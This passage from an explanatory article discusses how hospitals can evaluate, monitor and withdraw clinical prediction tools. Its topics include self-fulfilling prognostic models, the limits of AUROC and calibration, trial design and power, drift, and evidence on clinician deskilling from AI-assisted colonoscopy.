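| Hospital gives the high-risk group extra treatment that works | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Hospital sends the low-risk group home too early | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.62 |

In the third row, the hospital uses the same predictions to prevent half of the deaths in the high-risk group. The groups' death rates become more alike, so the AUROC falls to 0.60. A hospital that retired every model with an AUROC below 0.65 would drop this one and keep the one that caused 20 additional deaths. The last row shows the premature discharge that worries critics of these tools. It lowers the AUROC almost as much as successful prevention does, so a hospital can't tell from the fall alone which of the two has happened.

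*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can harm patients and still predict accurately. Its main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has therefore withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients who benefited most, and their earlier deaths make the model's ranking look even better.

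The proof assumes one treatment, one yes/no outcome and one yes/no fact that divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one of the groups. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors switch from treating everybody to treating only patients with a good outlook, the model is certain to be both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was beforehand.

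Under these conditions, a hospital can tell whether the model did harm from whether its AUROC rose or fell, provided the hospital knows whom it treated before and whom it treats now. Hospitals rarely meet the conditions, since doctors already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the method only for retrospective checks of tools that were introduced without a proper test. In their simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. This shows that such models are plausible, but not how many hospitals have one.

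Some real practices carry this risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment, but do not show that this has caused deaths. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold and stop receiving ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, nobody finds out, because none of them receive it. Even when the prediction was right and treatment would have failed, a death without treatment can't confirm it. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, this obstacle to learning is the core problem, even when the prediction did not change the outcome.

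### What calibration adds

Checking calibration would have shown the harm in the first example, because the model predicted 40 deaths in the high-risk group and 60 occurred. It would also have shown the successful prevention, where 20 patients died instead of the predicted 40. But a hospital that sees 60 deaths may update the model to predict a 60% risk of death, which restores calibration and makes treating these patients look even more futile.

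Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. If the predicted outcome is as common as before in every group, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect that outcome. But the proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so a discharge tool could stay well calibrated and still be useful. For example, clinicians might use a mortality score to send patients home two days sooner, as they intended, without any extra deaths. The score would then stay calibrated for death even though it had helped.

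### Deciding who sees the prediction

Neither measure of accuracy shows whether patients benefited, so a hospital has to compare patients whose clinicians had the prediction with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best design. It assigns the prediction to some caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes from one year with those from the next is easier but much less reliable.

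Randomising individual patients is the simplest option and needs the fewest patients, but a doctor who sees the score for some patients may apply what they learn to the others. Randomising doctors avoids some of this but works badly on a ward, where one member of a patient's team could have the score while another does not. NYU randomised patients because, according to Major and colleagues, the group of clinicians treating COVID-19 changed so quickly that nobody could have listed in advance the departments to randomise.

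Randomising whole wards or hospitals keeps the groups apart but costs statistical power, because patients on one ward resemble each other. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs three times as many patients.

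A hospital group that intends to install the tool everywhere can randomise the order in which sites receive it, as in COACH. This stepped-wedge design appeals to managers because every site eventually gets the tool, but the analysis has to allow for changes over time, which proved difficult in HiSTORIC, the Scottish troponin trial.

### Recording whether anyone saw it and acted

If outcomes do not change, the hospital will want to know whether the prediction didn't help or nobody used it. NYU couldn't tell from its logs, which counted how often the software prepared a score for display. A user who opened a list of two patients six times in a day added twelve to the total, even if they never scrolled to the score. Major and colleagues ask makers of health record software to log each user's clicks, scrolls and hovers, without adding work for clinicians.

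A useful log would also record the clinician's plan before and after the prediction appeared. If doctors look at the score for only a quarter of patients, the average effect is a quarter as large as if they looked at it for every patient, and a trial needs about 16 times as many patients to detect it.

The main analysis should still compare everyone assigned to have the score shown with everyone assigned to have it hidden. Comparing patients whose doctor looked at the score with those whose doctor didn't would have the same problem as the TREWS sepsis study, where the clinicians who responded quickly may have differed from the others in many ways. Researchers can use the log to help explain the result.

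### Measuring outcomes and harms

The main outcome should be something the patient would notice, such as survival, days spent at home or a return to normal activities. Length of stay matters to the hospital and usually to the patient, but a tool can shorten stays by leading clinicians to discharge people too soon. A trial of a discharge tool therefore needs at least three measures of harm.

Returns within 72 hours are more likely than later returns to result from the discharge itself. They are an imperfect measure, since a patient who comes back promptly on the advice given at discharge has been well cared for. The hospital also has to check for patients who returned to other hospitals.

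Evaluators need to count deaths after discharge from a death register, because a patient who dies at home never returns to the hospital. If they counted only returns, a tool that led clinicians to discharge patients who then died at home could appear to improve outcomes.

Missed diagnoses are the hardest of the three to count, because a disease that nobody looked for does not appear in the record. Reviewers who don't know whether the score was visible to clinicians can look for them in the records of patients who returned or died, and in a random sample of the rest. For some diseases, the hospital could also test a random sample of patients, regardless of what the tool predicted.

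All of these counts should cover everyone who arrived, including patients who stayed, for the same length of time after arrival. Rates per discharged patient can mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 arrivals, a hospital used to send 400 home, and 20 of them (5%) came back. With the tool, it sends home another 300 lower-risk patients, and nine of those come back. The return rate falls to 29 of 700, or 4.1%, even though nine more people return. Whether the extra discharges were worthwhile depends on what happened to those nine and how much the other 291 gained.

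The hospital should then report the results separately by predicted risk, age, sex, ethnicity, whether the patient lives alone, and how complete the record is, since missing information can produce a falsely low score. An overall benefit can hide harm to a small group. But measuring the effect in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients as precisely as the overall effect takes a trial ten times as large, so the hospital should name in advance the few groups it is most worried about. Finding no significant difference in a small group is very weak evidence that the tool doesn't harm those patients.

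### What a null safety result proves

Major and colleagues called NYU's score safe, although 20.9% of the 661 patients with visible scores returned within 30 days, compared with 18.0% of the 640 with hidden ones. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a difference between two proportions is

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

which here gives 2.9 ± 4.3 percentage points. The result is compatible with anything from about one fewer return per 100 patients to seven more.

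The trial was never large enough to settle this. Major and colleagues chose its size to have a 90% chance of detecting a half-day reduction in length of stay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in returns from 18.0% to 20.9%, each arm needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 2,900 patients

With about 650 per arm, the chance was roughly one in four.

Detecting rarer harms takes far more patients. The NYU trial had only 11 deaths after discharge, too few to interpret. Detecting a rise in such deaths from 0.5% to 0.75% would take more than 15,000 patients per arm. Combining several harms into one measure gives more events, but a fall in one harm can then hide a rise in another. NYU's combined measure was 26.8% with the score and 25.3% without it. The two figures are close partly because the group with the score had 13 fewer in-hospital deaths or hospice transfers,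 which offset some of its 23 additional returns.

The score is unlikely to have caused any additional returns, because few doctors looked at it and stays did not get shorter. For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about the safety of a score that doctors do follow. An unused tool may become harmful if the hospital persuades doctors to use it.

A better approach, which HiSTORIC used, is to set a limit on acceptable extra harm beforehand and then test whether the confidence interval stays below it. For a limit of three extra returns per 100, a trial would need about 2,600 patients per arm, assuming the score really makes no difference. Few single hospitals could recruit that many quickly, but a network of hospitals could.

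### Changes in patients and practice

A tool that passed its trial can stop working later because of changes that researchers call drift. The patients may change, as when a new variant of a virus arrives, or the hospital may buy a laboratory machine that gives slightly different readings. Clinical practice changes too. During the NYU trial, care for COVID-19 improved and stays became shorter, which left less room for the score to shorten them further.

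Drift is hard to tell apart from the effect of the tool, since both alter the relation between predictions and outcomes. A hospital can distinguish them by continuing to hide the score for a small random share of patients after the trial ends. Suppose the model predicts a death rate of 10%, but only 7% of patients with visible scores die. If 7% of patients with hidden scores also die, the patients or their care have changed, and the model needs updating. If 10% of patients with hidden scores die, the model is still accurate and the tool is saving lives.

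Patients with hidden scores are also the best source of data for retraining, because the predictions did not influence their care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and accepts that the model will then have less to learn from. Once a trial has shown that the score saves lives, hiding it is hard to justify. The hospital could then randomise the order in which wards receive each new version of the tool.

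For the same reason, poor test results from a hospital already using a tool don't prove that the tool is bad. Staff may have acted on its warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted. This could in principle explain the poor results that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's early sepsis model, which Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention, but nobody has shown that it happened there.

### Loss of skill

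Clinicians who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

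Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software was active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

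| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found about as many cancers as before (six and eight), so the missed adenomas may have been mostly small.

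Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. They argue that this could have inflated the apparent benefit in earlier trials of AI colonoscopy, if using AI on other days had made doctors in the comparison group worse. The same problem could affect any trial in which the same clinicians work with and without a tool, including one that permanently hides some scores. A hospital therefore needs a record of how its clinicians performed before it introduced the tool.

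The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that a heavier workload could by itself have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. Zhou also notes that differences between the two groups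 of patients probably remained after adjustment.

The detection rates on days with AI give the critics some support. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar rise would have taken the doctors from their earlier rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3% with the software on. Detection with AI was therefore roughly a quarter lower than expected, while detection without AI was a fifth lower than before. A change in workload or patients would lower both rates in this way, but so would a general loss of attention from using AI, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

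The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection rates without AI did not fall after the software was introduced, and doctors who had started with a high rate improved. The team included developers of the software, and none of the doctors were beginners, who may be more at risk of losing skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish team now describes its study as a source of hypotheses and wants randomised trials.

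It is therefore reasonable to worry about loss of skill, but there is little evidence of it, and colonoscopy may be a poor guide to discharge decisions, which depend less on spotting things quickly. But checking for it is fairly easy. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI and schedule regular periods of work with the AI switched off. They accept that clinicians may practise some tasks less and give their attention to other work, provided the clinicians can still manage when the tool fails. For a discharge score, staff could estimate the risk for a sample of patients before seeing the prediction, and the department could compare those estimates with outcomes year by year.

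### When to switch a tool off

Before a hospital launches a tool, it should write down what would lead it to withdraw the tool, because the people who championed it will find it hard to judge later. After its trial, NYU planned a procedure for removing unsafe or ineffective systems, starting with the COVID-19 score. Major and colleagues call this a sundown protocol.

Some problems justify switching a tool off the same day:

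- the software is reading wrong, missing or outdated data for many patients
- a review traces a death or serious injury to a fault in the tool that could affect other patients
- returns, deaths or missed diagnoses in patients with visible scores exceed the agreed limit, either overall or in one of the groups named beforehand.

Others call for a decision within weeks or months:

- predictions no longer match outcomes in patients whose scores are hidden, and updating the model doesn't correct this
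- clinicians rarely look at the prediction, or look and never change a plan
- a trial large enough to find a worthwhile benefit has found none
- the hospital doesn't record enough to tell whether any of these things is happening.

Neither list includes a falling AUROC. If the AUROC falls, the hospital should find out why, since the tool may be preventing the outcome it predicts.

Staff who check the harm figures every month also need a stricter standard than p < 0.05. With ten checks during a trial, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in five, even if the tool does no harm. Statisticians can set limits that allow for repeated checks.

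Lack of benefit is reason enough to stop using a tool, because it still takes up money and attention. Zhou reports that her unit at Stanford tried a different AI system for colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep it.

Unless the tool is dangerous, the hospital can withdraw it from one ward at a time, in random order, and keep measuring the same outcomes. This gives staff who depend on the tool time to adjust, and the hospital can restore it if patients do worse without it.
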